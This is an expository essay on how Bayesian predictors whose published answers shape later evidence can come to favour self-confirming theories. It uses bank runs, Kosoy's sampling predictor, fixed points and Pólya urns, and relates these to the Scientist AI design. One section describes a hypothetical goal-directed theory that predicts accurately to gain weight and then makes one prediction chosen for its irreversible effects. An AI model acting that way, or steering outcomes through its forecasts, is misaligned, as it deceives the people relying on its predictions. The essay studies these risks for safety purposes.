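# Self-confirming theories in Bayesian predictors whose answers shape later evidence

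## How Bayesian updating credits a theory, and how a forecast can change the evidence

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps cause the event it predicts. Sociologists have studied such predictions since the 1940s, economists for longer, and some machine learning researchers have studied them since 2020 under the name "performative prediction". They pose a problem for a predictor that learns by Bayesian updating, which gives more weight to theories that made the observed data more probable. If people act on the predictor's answers, those answers influence some of the later data, and a theory can gain weight because publishing its prediction helped make it come true.

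Suppose a forecaster whom depositors trust announces that a solvent bank will probably fail. The depositors withdraw their money, and within days the bank runs out of cash and closes. Should the theory behind the forecast, that banks of this kind are frail, get credit because the forecast came true?

Merton (1948) told nearly the same story in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the essay that named the phenomenon. His fictional Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency brings in a crowd of depositors. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and the bank fails. In Merton's version, a rumour causes the failure rather than an expert's forecast. He wrote that the prophet will afterwards cite events "as proof that he was right from the very beginning", although the bank would have survived for many years had nobody spread the rumour. Merton thought the effect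 was peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, includes this mistake about causes in his definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. On his account, people in a bank run believe that the bank was insolvent, that they noticed, and that it failed because of its insolvency, when their own withdrawals caused the failure. He offers a counterfactual test, which asks whether the outcome would change if the belief did. This bank would have survived if depositors had thought it sound, whereas an insolvent bank fails whatever they think. The mistake is reasonable, as Biggs grants, because many banks do fail from insolvency and the two sequences look alike to depositors.

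Merton's prophet may be vain or dishonest when he cites events his prophecy helped cause as proof that he was right. A Bayesian predictor can reach the same conclusion through ordinary arithmetic alone.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, a weight on each theory before the data come in. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the rule for updating it: a theory's new weight, its posterior, is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood, the probability that the theory gave to the data. Dividing one theory's posterior by another's cancels the constant of proportionality and leaves the odds form:

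posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable one theory made the data than the other did.

Suppose a certain class of bank fails within the year with probability 5% under theory S (sound) and 60% under theory F (frail). Both theories treat the banks as independent, so each bank's outcome multiplies the odds between S and F separately.

| Fate of one bank | Probability under S | Probability under F | Factor applied to the odds of F over S |
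|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 |
| Survives | 0.95 | 0.40 | about 0.42 |

Now the predictor warns about ten banks, and six of them fail. The likelihood ratio for F over S is (0.60/0.05)^6 × (0.40/0.95)^4, or about 94,000. Even if F began with a weight of one in a thousand and S had the rest, the odds would move from 999 to 1 against F to about 94 to 1 in its favour, a probability of nearly 99%.

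All ten banks in this example were sound, and each had a 5% chance of failing without a warning. The warnings caused the runs that closed the six.

The calculation is correct. F did give six failures in ten a probability 94,000 times higher than S did, and 60% is a better forecast than 5% for banks that have just received a public warning. But S and F, as stated, do not distinguish between banks with a warning and banks without one, so a predictor that has only these two theories will also put the chance of failure near 60% for a bank that nobody has warned about, where the true figure is 5%. Anyone who reads the 94,000 as evidence about the banks' finances repeats the prophet's error.

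The data that could correct this come from silent cases, in which the predictor published nothing. Suppose the same predictor watched twenty banks in silence and one failed. Those twenty outcomes would divide the odds of F over S by more than a million, which would more than cancel the evidence from the ten warnings. But a predictor that publishes every answer never sees a silent case. Medical researchers sometimes create the equivalent on purpose. Biggs describes trials in which one group of patients knowingly receives a painkiller while another, without being told, receives it through an intravenous drip. The difference in pain between the groups measures how much the patients' belief adds to the drug's effect. Historians of banking have no such experiment. They test whether a bank's earlier finances and outside economic shocks predict its failure, and they count a self-fulfilling run as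 plausible only where those factors don't explain the failure.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior almost surely converges on the true theory as observations accumulate, provided that theory had some prior weight. In truth, the ten banks fail 60% of the time after a warning and 5% of the time otherwise, and neither S nor F matches those rates. Statisticians call a set of theories that omits the true one misspecified. The theorem doesn't apply to such a set, and a thousand more warned banks would only push F closer to certainty. Adding a theory M, in which the warning causes the failure, would make it possible for the posterior to converge on the truth.

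### From weights on theories to a published number

A posterior assigns weights to theories, but people who consult a predictor usually want the probability of an event. The predictor calculates this by averaging the theories' probabilities for the event, weighted by their posteriors. When F's weight is one in a thousand, the chance that the next bank fails is 0.001 × 0.60 + 0.999 × 0.05, or about 5.1%. After the ten warnings, the same calculation gives about 59%. The evidence that the warnings produced therefore makes the next warning far more alarming than anything the predictor would have published at the start.

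*Superintelligent Agents* recommends averaging over theories as a cautious approach. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the average still gives that harm some probability, whereas a predictor that picked one theory might ignore it. Nobody can list every theory and compute the average exactly, so the paper proposes training a neural network to approximate it. This caution has limits. In the bank example, an average over S and F always falls between 5% and 60%, and it is the same whether or not a warning is given.

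The paper follows a 1964 idea of Ray Solomonoff's and bases a theory's prior on its description length, the number of bits needed to write the theory down in some chosen language. The prior falls exponentially with length. If every extra bit halves it, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts about a thousand to one behind, roughly where F started above. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor, because when two theories fit the data equally well, the shorter one is more probable, and a longer one has to predict better to make up for its lower prior. The ten banks raised F's odds by a factor of about 94,000, enough to offset about 16.5 extra bits, since 2^16.5 is close to 94,000.

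A theory's penalty depends on the language used to describe it, and *Superintelligent Agents* concedes that the choice of language is an important question. The penalty still matters for self-confirming theories, because an account of banks that also describes how depositors respond to forecasts will usually take more bits than one that leaves the depositors out, so it tends to start with less weight.

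### What publication can do to the evidence

So far, the warning has affected the event itself, which also happens outside bank runs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the machine-learning work, gives the example of a lender whose model rates some customers as likely to default. The lender charges those customers more interest, and the higher payments make them more likely to default.

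A published answer can also change how people record an event without changing the event itself. For example, a bank examiner who has read the warning might record a bank with borderline accounts as insolvent when she would otherwise have passed it. Biggs would not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because he requires the predicted event to actually happen and classes mere misperception as confirmation bias. That distinction is sensible in sociology, but it doesn't affect Bayesian updating, because the likelihood ratio is calculated from the record. An entry that reads "failed" multiplies the odds of F by 12 whether it resulted from a bank run or an examiner's judgement.

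A forecast can also defeat itself. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" and set it aside in a footnote. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation service that recommends the fastest road out of a concert, and so many drivers take it that the road jams. In the banking case, a regulator might read the warning and lend the bank enough cash to survive. If the bank really was frail, the predictor now records a survival, and F loses more than half its odds even though it was true and the warning led to the rescue. Publishing a forecast can therefore reduce the weight of a true theory as well as increase that of a false one.

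It is often hard to predict how an audience will react to a forecast. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which examines prediction markets on elections, argues that a public forecast can further hurt a candidate who seems to be losing ground. It can also keep the favourite's supporters at home or prompt the trailing side to act. The paper leaves the size of these effects as an open empirical question, and it seems right to treat any claim that a given forecast caused its outcome the same way.

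### Response functions and fixed points

Economists formulated a precise version of this problem before machine learning researchers did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change the activity it described and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster could in principle account for people's reactions and publish a forecast that would still be right after they had read it.

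The response function r(q) gives the true chance of an event when the published probability is q. If a published 30% frightens enough depositors to make the bank's true chance of failure 45%, then r(0.30) = 0.45, and the forecast is too low once people have read it. A fixed point is a published probability that equals the true chance after publication, so that r(q) = q. If a published 60% leads to a true chance of 60%, then 0.60 is a fixed point.

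Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one fixed point exists whenever the response function is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a graph of r(q) against q, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal r(q) = q. Since r(q) is a probability, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at q = 0 and ends on or below it at q = 1, so a continuous curve must meet the diagonal at least once.

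There may be several such points, and a system can move between them. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which the true chance of an event depends on the average belief of a crowd through an S-shaped curve. Each member of the crowd learns from what happens while gradually discounting the past. The average belief appears to settle at a fixed point but occasionally reverses suddenly. These reversals are rarer when people discount the past more slowly.

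A forecast at a fixed point is accurate, but that accuracy does not vindicate the theory that produced it. In the bank example, banks fail in about 60% of cases after the predictor publishes a 60% forecast. The predictor is well calibrated on this record, but the record does not show that the same banks would fail 5% of the time if the predictor published no forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point about models retrained on data that their own deployment produced. They compare the stable points of that process to echo chambers, since the data collected there do not refute the model.

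They also distinguish two ways a predictor can reduce its errors. It can learn, by fitting the world as it is, or steer, by moving the world to a state it can predict more easily. Much of the safety concern about powerful predictors is about steering, because a system that gains from accurate forecasts might come to choose answers for their effects. In the bank example, F gained weight through learning alone, from outcomes that the predictor had no incentive to influence.

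That makes the problem relevant to Scientist AI, a design that *Superintelligent Agents* proposed in 2025. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since developed it into a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system was still under construction in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Given a question, Scientist AI is meant to return an approximation of the Bayesian posterior probability of the answer. Its training must never favour a predictor for the effects its published answers would have, a rule meant to keep it from steering events. Bengio and colleagues accept that an honest posterior can still be mistaken, for instance when the set of theories is misspecified. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the Montreal organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded to build the system, Fornasiere, Richardson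 and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that forecasts can change what they forecast and that a predictor which ignores this risks systematic error. It remains to ask when a false theory gains weight because people acted on its published predictions, in a predictor that nothing rewards for outcomes, and whether this would happen in Scientist AI.

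## A predictor that samples its answers and ignores their effect

The Predict-O-Matic, from a story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, is an imaginary machine that forecasts whatever people ask it to. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He wrote that learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data, and that finding a forecast that stays true after people have heard it takes extra work. He imagined a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, realises that saying so would lower the price, and searches for a column that would still be right after publication, which an ordinary predictor does not do. Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of how things might go wrong anyway.

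In a comment under the post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, described a Bayesian predictor that draws a theory at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and announces what that theory predicts. The predictor has no model of itself and does no search, yet it still drifts towards self-fulfilling answers. When a self-fulfilling theory gains weight, the predictor draws it more often, which produces more evidence for it. Kosoy concluded that such a theory will come to dominate the posterior if it starts out probable enough.

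### The feedback with two theories

In Kosoy's example, every round ends in outcome A or outcome B. If the predictor announces "A", A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces "B", B always happens. Her predictor considers infinitely many theories, but the feedback is easier to see with two. Suppose one theory gives A a 20% chance in every round, the other gives it 80%, and both start with equal weight.

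The predictor draws one of the two theories and then draws an outcome from it, so at first it announces "A" half the time. If it announces "A", A almost certainly follows, which multiplies the odds of the 80% theory by 0.80/0.20, or 4. The predictor then announces "A" with probability 68%. If A gets three outcomes ahead of B, the odds reach 64 to 1, and from then on the predictor announces "A" in nearly 80% of rounds and A happens nearly as often. If the first few announcements had been "B", the odds would have shifted toward the 20% theory in the same way.

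Two copies of this predictor, running in identical worlds, can therefore become almost certain of contradictory theories. A few early sampled answers would determine which theory each copy comes to believe, and each copy would be well calibrated on its own record.

### The proof that the predictor converges on B

In Kosoy's version, each theory gives A a fixed chance p in every round, and there is one theory for each possible value of p. All of them treat the rounds as independent, so none allows the announcements to affect what happens, and the set is misspecified. She argues that if the prior gives some weight to every interval of values of p, the predictor ends up announcing "B" all the time.

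Her sketch of a proof supposes that, in the long run, the predictor announces "B" in at least a fraction f of rounds, where f is less than 1. B follows every announcement of "B" and 1% of the announcements of "A", so B happens in at least this fraction of rounds:

f′ = f + 0.01(1 − f)

This is larger than f. Since the prior gives every interval positive probability, the posterior converges on the frequency in the record, and the predictor must eventually announce "B" with a frequency of at least f′. The same reasoning then applies to f′. Starting from zero, the guaranteed share of "B" rises to 1%, then 1.99%, then about 2.97%, with each step closing a hundredth of the remaining gap to 100%. It passes one half at step 69 and 99% at step 459. The share of "B" must therefore approach 100%, because the same argument raises any lower guaranteed share.

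The condition on the prior is essential. The predictor with two theories doesn't meet it, and can stay at 20% or 80% forever because it has no theory slightly closer to B that it could move to.

### How long convergence takes

The comment gives no rate. The derivation that follows is not in it, and assumes a standard kind of prior (a Beta distribution) that works like a few imaginary rounds observed before the real ones. Let N be the number of rounds so far, including the imaginary ones, and let a be the share of them that ended in A. This share is also the posterior mean for A, and therefore the probability that the predictor announces "A" next. A then happens with probability 0.99a, so the expected share after the next round is

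(aN + 0.99a)/(N + 1) = a(1 − 0.01/(N + 1))

If every announcement came true, the expected share would not change. The 1% of "A" announcements that fail lower it, but each new round has less effect as the record grows. Multiplying the factors by which the expected share shrinks in each round shows that a falls roughly as N^(−0.01). To halve a, N has to grow by a factor of 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Each step in the proof requires the record to become about 2.7 times as long.

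Suppose the predictor starts with one imaginary A and one imaginary B, so that a is 50%. The expected value of a is still about 44% after a million rounds and 41% after a billion. If there had been one round per second since the Big Bang, it would now be about 34%.

Probabilists study the same process as an urn of coloured balls. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) includes an urn in which drawing a black ball always adds another black one, while drawing a white ball adds a white one with a fixed probability and otherwise a black one. The urn matches the predictor when that probability is 99%, with each draw representing an announcement and each added ball a recorded outcome. Janson's theorem then implies that the number of white balls grows as n^0.99 times a random positive factor, where n is the number of draws, so their share falls as n^(−0.01).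 This confirms the rate for individual runs as well as for the average.

The random factor matters far more than the decline. By Janson's formula, its standard deviation is about 0.30 for an urn that starts with one ball of each colour. After a million rounds, the drift towards B would have moved the average a across separate runs by only six percentage points, to 44%, while the standard deviation between runs would be about 26 points. Within any single run, the posterior's standard deviation would be only about 0.05 percentage points, so the predictor would be nearly certain of its value of a, even though chance in the early rounds had largely determined it.

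So Kosoy's conclusion about B is correct but makes almost no practical difference with her numbers. Early, accidental lock-in is the more realistic worry. Convergence is much faster when announcements influence outcomes less. If A happens with probability s after "A" and with probability t after "B", its overall probability is t + (s − t)a. The same calculation gives a fixed point at t/(1 − s + t), and the expected distance from it shrinks as N^−(1 − s + t).

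| Chance of A after "A" | Chance of A after "B" | Long-run share of "A" announcements | Growth in data that halves the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | about 1.3 × 10^30 times |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 1,024 times |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 4 times |
| 60% | 45% | 53% | about 2.3 times |

In the first row, the audience makes almost any answer come true, so the data rarely contradict the predictor. In the last row, people respond only a little to its answers, and it soon settles near 53% wherever it started.

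The slow rate also depends on keeping all the data. If the predictor in effect uses data from only its last M rounds, the weight of new evidence doesn't shrink over time, and the expected value of a halves about every 69M rounds. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a similar contrast for linear regression. A model retrained only on its latest outputs collapses with probability one, while one retrained on all its outputs so far almost surely does not. In the second case, the old data also preserve the effects of early accidents, and the model's expected next estimate equals its current one, as in the A/B model when every announcement comes true.

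### Why no reward is needed

Nothing in the A/B model pays the predictor for being right. The theories nevertheless compete on their accuracy. A theory's log score for a round is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so after any number of rounds

weight of a theory ∝ prior × exp(sum of its log scores)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Updating therefore increases the influence on the next answer of theories that gave the observed outcome a higher probability than the others did.

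Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock showed in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) that one kind of betting market performs exactly this calculation. Each bettor holds a fixed belief and stakes money by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The market price equals the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. After each outcome, a bettor's wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probability he gave that outcome to its probability under the market price. This is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of weight. In a simulation with 100 bettors, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, after which the distribution of wealth almost perfectly matched the posterior of a Bayesian who started by treating all possible frequencies as equally likely.

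The bettors in this market ignore their own effect on the price, just as the theories in the A/B model ignore the announcements. If a bettor's belief becomes the public forecast and people act on it, he gets richer without planning to.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that the market's total log loss exceeds that of any bettor by at most ln(1/w), where w is the bettor's initial share of the wealth. For a theory with a prior of one in a thousand, that is about 6.9, however many rounds follow. The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses, so it also covers outcomes that the predictor's own answers caused. But it compares the theories only on the sequence that occurred, and different announcements would have produced a different sequence and perhaps a different winner.

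### Drift and incentive

A forecaster who understood the A/B world and wanted a high score would announce "B" from the first round on, because "B" always comes true and "A" fails 1% of the time. The Bayesian predictor also shifts toward "B", but its data must grow by a factor of 10^30 for its share of "A" announcements to halve. It shifts because it records slightly more Bs than it announced, not because it prefers the more reliable answer.

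The Bayesian predictor and a forecaster rewarded for correct announcements can also settle on different answers. In the last row of the table, the announcement "A" comes true 60% of the time and "B" 55%. The rewarded forecaster would always say "A" and be right in 60% of rounds. The Bayesian predictor settles at announcing "A" about 53% of the time and is right in about 58% of rounds. Further training will not raise that figure, because the predictor is matching the frequency of A in its record and nothing compares announcement policies.

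In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasters that have an incentive to influence the events they predict. Such a forecaster reports the probability that maximises its expected score, knowing that the report will change the odds of the event. They show that even under scoring rules that reward honesty when forecasts have no influence, the best-scoring report generally differs from the probability the forecaster would assign to the event after making that report. They also examined learners that treat the outcomes as fixed while adjusting the prediction, then repeat the process on the new outcomes. Under suitable conditions these learners arrive at fixed points, where the prediction matches the outcomes it produces, and contingent facts such as the starting values determine which one they reach.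 The Bayesian predictor is similar to these learners. It does not search for the answer with the most rewarding effects, which removes one danger, but the prior and chance still determine which self-confirming answer it reaches.

Kosoy's second remark qualifies this. A rich enough set of theories might include some that amount to goal-directed agents. Such a theory could predict accurately to build up weight, then make one prediction chosen for its irreversible effects on the world. If the prediction fulfilled itself, the theory would gain more weight; if it proved false, the theory would lose weight, but perhaps too late to matter. She thought a powerful predictor would probably come across such theories, for example ones in which the world is a simulation run by another agent. The A/B model has no counterpart to this danger, because its theories are fixed chances of A and cannot plan. In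 a richer set, theories may have incentives even if the updating rule has none.

### What the argument assumes

Nobody in the thread replied to Kosoy directly, but several exchanges bear on her assumptions. She assumes, for example, that the predictor learns from the outcomes of its own answers as they arrive. Lukas Finnveden argued that training a predictor on what happens after it speaks will favour models that find fixed points. Maxwell answered that he had in mind a fixed dataset, which the predictor's answers cannot change. Finnveden agreed that they were describing different setups, though he thought people might train a system on the outcomes of its answers while believing they were using a fixed dataset.

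The feedback continues even if the predictor delays its updates. Suppose the A/B predictor answers m rounds without learning and then updates on all of them at once. The expected share of A is multiplied by 1 − 0.01m/(N + m), a slightly smaller drop than if it had updated after every round. The feedback stops only if the outcomes never enter the data.

The argument depends more on the assumption that no theory allows for influence. The A/B predictor keeps announcing both outcomes, so its record already includes what follows each announcement. When the two announcements are about equally common, a theory with a separate chance of A for each would nearly double its odds against the best fixed-chance theory in a typical round. Without such a theory, varying the answers doesn't help. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) makes the general point that learners whose models are all wrong can keep false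 beliefs that depend on their own actions, even if they never stop experimenting.

Demski wrote in the thread that a system which does not look for fixed points may still converge on self-fulfilling answers, or may keep giving inconsistent ones forever. He described a person who tends to do whatever the machine predicts, so that his behaviour becomes more regular and the machine's forecasts of it more confident, although neither is trying to reach a fixed point. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) proves that a learner can also fail to converge when it acts on a model drawn from its posterior, much as Kosoy's predictor does. If acting on each model produces evidence against that model, the posterior never settles on one, even with infinite data. The predictor with only the 20% and 80% theories would behave this way if every announcement prevented the outcome it predicted.

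Finally, Kosoy assumed that the predictor samples its answers because she was thinking of long outputs, such as the text of the next US president's inauguration speech. The single most probable text would be very untypical, and a list of probabilities for all possible texts would be impossibly long. The assumption is realistic for language models, which do generate text by sampling. In the A/B model, however, the result depends on it. A predictor that always announced the likelier outcome would announce "A" in every round once a was above one half. A would then happen 99% of the time, and the predictor would usually never move towards B. With only two outcomes, a predictor can also publish the probability itself, and people then react to that number instead of to a random draw.

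## A predictor that publishes a probability

Scientist AI would publish a probability, such as 60%, whereas the predictor in the A/B model announced a randomly drawn outcome. Publishing a probability removes one source of chance, but the answer still affects what happens, and the long-run result depends on the response function r.

Suppose the predictor publishes its posterior mean m and then updates as if the answer had no effect. As before, each theory gives the event a fixed chance, and the prior works like a few imaginary observations. Let N be the number of observations, including the imaginary ones, so that m is the share of them in which the event happened. With N = 10 and m = 0.6, that is six out of ten. If the event happens next, m rises to 7/11, or about 0.64. If it doesn't, m falls to 6/11, or about 0.55. The event happens with probability r(m), so the expected new share is (mN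 + r(m))/(N + 1), and the expected change is

(r(m) − m)/(N + 1)

If a published 60% leads to a true chance of 56%, for example, m falls by 0.04/11 on average, or about 0.004.

So m tends to fall when publishing it makes the event less likely than announced, and to rise when publishing it makes the event more likely. At a fixed point, where r(m) = m, it has no tendency either way. A fixed point is stable if the slope of r there is below 1. If m is then slightly above the fixed point, fewer events occur than predicted, and the record lowers m back toward it. If the slope is above 1, more events occur than predicted, and m moves further away.

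The divisor N + 1 makes m change slowly. The sum of the fractions 1/11, 1/12, 1/13 and so on grows roughly as the logarithm of N, so m gets about as much push while the record grows from 10 observations to 100 as it does between 100 and 1,000. The total push has no limit, but each further increase of the same size takes ten times as much data as the one before.

### Partial influence

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses a simple response function in which the audience pulls the true chance part of the way towards the forecast:

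r(m) = (1 − α)θ + αm

Here θ is the chance of the event without any influence from the forecast, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of that influence. Chan studied experts who earn more for accurate forecasts, but the function applies equally to a predictor that earns nothing. The A/B model follows the same equation on average, with θ = 0 and α = 0.99.

The slope of this function is α. If α is below 1, the only fixed point is θ, and it is stable. As in the A/B model, the expected gap between m and θ shrinks as a power of N, here roughly N^−(1 − α). In the table, a predictor starts at m = 0.6 with N = 10, and the uninfluenced rate is 0.2.

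| Influence α | Expected m at N = 100 | Expected m at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

With α = 0.9 the predictor moves in the right direction, but after nearly ten thousand real observations it still publishes about 40% for an event whose uninfluenced rate is 20%. By then its posterior standard deviation is only half a percentage point, so it assigns almost no probability to a rate near 20%. Chance in the early observations also affects the result, so m at that stage would have a standard deviation of 8 or 9 points across separate runs.

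Statisticians have recently started to work on this false precision. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derived a central limit theorem for estimates that influence their own data, which makes it possible to calculate confidence intervals for them. A 2026 paper with the same main title tests such intervals in simulations of repeated retraining. Its 95% intervals for the stable point contained that point slightly more than 95% of the time. A conventional interval describes the value that the first retraining produces and does not account for the remaining distance to the stable point. The predictor's narrow posterior also leaves out this distance.

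Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, finds the same rate of correction for a language model that its developers repeatedly retrain on a growing pool of real text and text from its own earlier versions. The model's distance from the real distribution shrinks as a power of the number of rounds, and the exponent is the real share of each new batch. If a tenth of the new text is real, the exponent is 0.1, as it is here when α = 0.9. If the developers instead train only on the latest mixture, the distance falls by a tenth every round and halves in about seven rounds. Both results assume that each round has enough data to eliminate sampling error, and a small record does not have enough.

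Hardt therefore expects repeated retraining to settle on quality eventually, even if clicks on a platform depend 90% on how prominently it displays an item and only 10% on the item's quality. The table shows how long this can take for a predictor that keeps all its data.

His paper also contains a more serious limitation. Chan's function returns m to θ only because the weights on θ and m add up to one. In Hardt's more general model the weights need not add up to one, and when they don't, retraining settles on a rescaled version of the underlying signal. He concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but may not preserve the absolute numbers. This matters for a predictor that outputs a probability, because its answer is an absolute number.

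Even a small constant effect of publishing can cause a large error. Suppose, in the example, that any published forecast about a bank, whatever the number, worries a few depositors and adds four percentage points to the chance of failure. With α = 0.9 and θ = 0.2, the response function becomes r(m) = 0.06 + 0.9m, and its fixed point is 0.6. The long-run answer shifts by the constant effect multiplied by 1/(1 − α), which is 10 here, so four points become forty.

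The published record contains evidence of α, and Hardt shows how to calculate it from two consecutive rounds of retraining. Suppose that the event follows a published 60% in 56% of cases, and a published 56% in 52.4%. The forecast fell by 4 points and the frequency by 3.6, so α is 0.9, and the fixed point is (0.56 − 0.9 × 0.60)/0.1, or 0.2. The calculation needs a lot of data, since even with 10,000 cases in each round, sampling error would leave the estimate of α uncertain by about 0.18. Someone also has to look for the pattern, and a predictor whose theories all ignore the answer cannot use it. Even if α is known exactly, the record does not show how much of the remaining chance comes from θ and how much from a constant push, because only their sum appears in the data.

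### Full influence and the Pólya urn

At α = 1 the event happens with the probability the predictor publishes, so r(m) = m. The predictor's record then behaves like a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. At each step, which repeats indefinitely, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. Here black balls stand for observations in which the event happened, white balls stand for the others, and the share of black balls is the published probability.

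Drawing a black ball makes black more likely on the next draw, but the expected share of black balls after a draw equals the share before it. This is because the chance of adding a black ball equals the current share of black balls.

The actual share moves a lot at first and then less and less. In three draws, the order black, black, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. White, black, black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12, and so does black, white, black. The probability of exactly two blacks is therefore 1/4, and the same calculation gives 1/4 for none, one and three. For any number of draws, every possible count of black balls is equally likely. In the long run, the share settles at a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

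An urn that starts with six black balls and four white ones, like the predictor at m = 0.6 and N = 10, has a less even spread of outcomes. The final share of black balls still averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. About one run in ten ends below 40%, and about one in twelve ends above 80%. In each run the predictor becomes as confident in its final value as if it had measured a fixed rate. Hardt's model of a system that trains only on its own output stays where it began because he assumes unlimited data in each round, whereas with finite data the final value depends on chance.

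The predictor could not detect the problem from its record of published cases, even with a better set of theories. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025), a review of urn models and their uses, describes the relevant equivalence. Draws from a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour have the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random, with all biases equally likely. If the predictor adds a theory in which the event's probability equals the published forecast, that theory gives every possible record the same probability as the original theories do on average, so published cases never change the odds between it and the original set. Only silent cases could separate the two. Under partial influence, by contrast, the frequency of the event departs from the forecast, and enough data would expose the difference.

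### Several fixed points

In the Pólya urn every share is a fixed point. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, studied urns in which the chance of adding a red ball is any continuous function of the current share of red. They proved that the share converges with probability one to a fixed point of that function, though chance may determine which one. If the function never reaches 0 or 1, the share has some chance of converging to a fixed point where the function's slope is below 1, but no chance of converging to one where the slope is above 1. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) includes a version of the theorem for smooth functions that still holds when a constant is added to the number of draws, which is the effect of a prior here.

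Consider this response function:

r(m) = m − (m − 0.1)(m − 0.8)(m − 0.9)

Its fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, with slopes of 0.44, 1.07 and 0.92. The theorem implies that m ends at 0.1 or 0.9 and never at 0.8. From a start above 0.8, m tends towards 0.9. From a start below 0.8, it tends towards 0.1, because when the published forecast is 35%, for example, the event happens only 29% of the time. If the bank's chance of failure without any forecast is 10%, an answer of 0.1 is correct when no forecast is published and 0.9 is 80 points too high, yet both are well calibrated when one is published.

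With little data, a few chance outcomes can move the predictor across the boundary. Suppose it starts at m = 0.7 with N = 10. If the event happens six times in a row, which has a probability of about 18%, m reaches 13/16, or just over 0.81, and is now expected to rise further. With N = 1,000, the same six events would raise m by less than 0.002.

How fast m moves depends on its current value. Ignoring chance, m falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when the record grows about 200-fold, and from 0.7 to 0.2 when it grows about 500,000-fold. Above the boundary, the forecast is almost perfectly self-fulfilling. When the predictor publishes 85%, the event happens about 85.2% of the time, so m moves very slowly, and the record would have to grow about 10^16-fold for m to go from 0.82 to 0.88. By the theorem, 0.9 attracts m, but in any realistic record the predictor would stay close to where its early observations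 left it, much as in a Pólya urn.

Ordinary imitation can produce a response curve with several stable points. Franchini describes a market in which each new customer consults three randomly chosen earlier purchases of two rival products and follows the majority with probability p. An even split is stable when p is below 5/6. Above that, the market settles at one of two unequal splits, which at p = 0.9 are about 85 to 15 in favour of one product or the other. He also cites experiments in which a less appealing option lost an artificial early lead. Imitation can lock in an early advantage only if the slope of the response curve reaches 1 somewhere.

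### Forecasts that defeat themselves

If people act to prevent what the predictor forecasts, r falls as m rises. A continuous curve that only falls crosses the diagonal just once, with a negative slope, so it has a single stable fixed point. The predictor reaches this point faster than it would learn a fixed rate.

Suppose a bank fails with probability 80% if nobody warns the regulator, and a warning reduces this in proportion to the published probability m, so that the failure rate is r(m) = 0.8 − 0.6m. The fixed point is m = 0.5. A predictor that starts at the correct rate for a bank without a warning, m = 0.8 with N = 10, is expected to publish about 51% by N = 100. It has no self-fulfilling belief, and its forecasts become accurate for banks when they are published. But they are about thirty percentage points too low for a bank that nobody has warned about, which could mislead a regulator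 who wonders whether the warnings are worth having.

Chan's second response function has a similar effect. In it, a forecast close to 0 or 1 moves the true chance towards one half. If the original chance is 20%, the predictor settles at about 27%.

Reactions that change suddenly at a cutoff are harder to handle. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin in which students just below the cutoff are more likely to graduate than students just above it. The paper also discusses an extreme version, in which the event always happens after a forecast of one half or less and never happens after a higher one. No forecast is then a fixed point. A predictor that retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever.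 One that retrains on all past outcomes publishes 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching one half.

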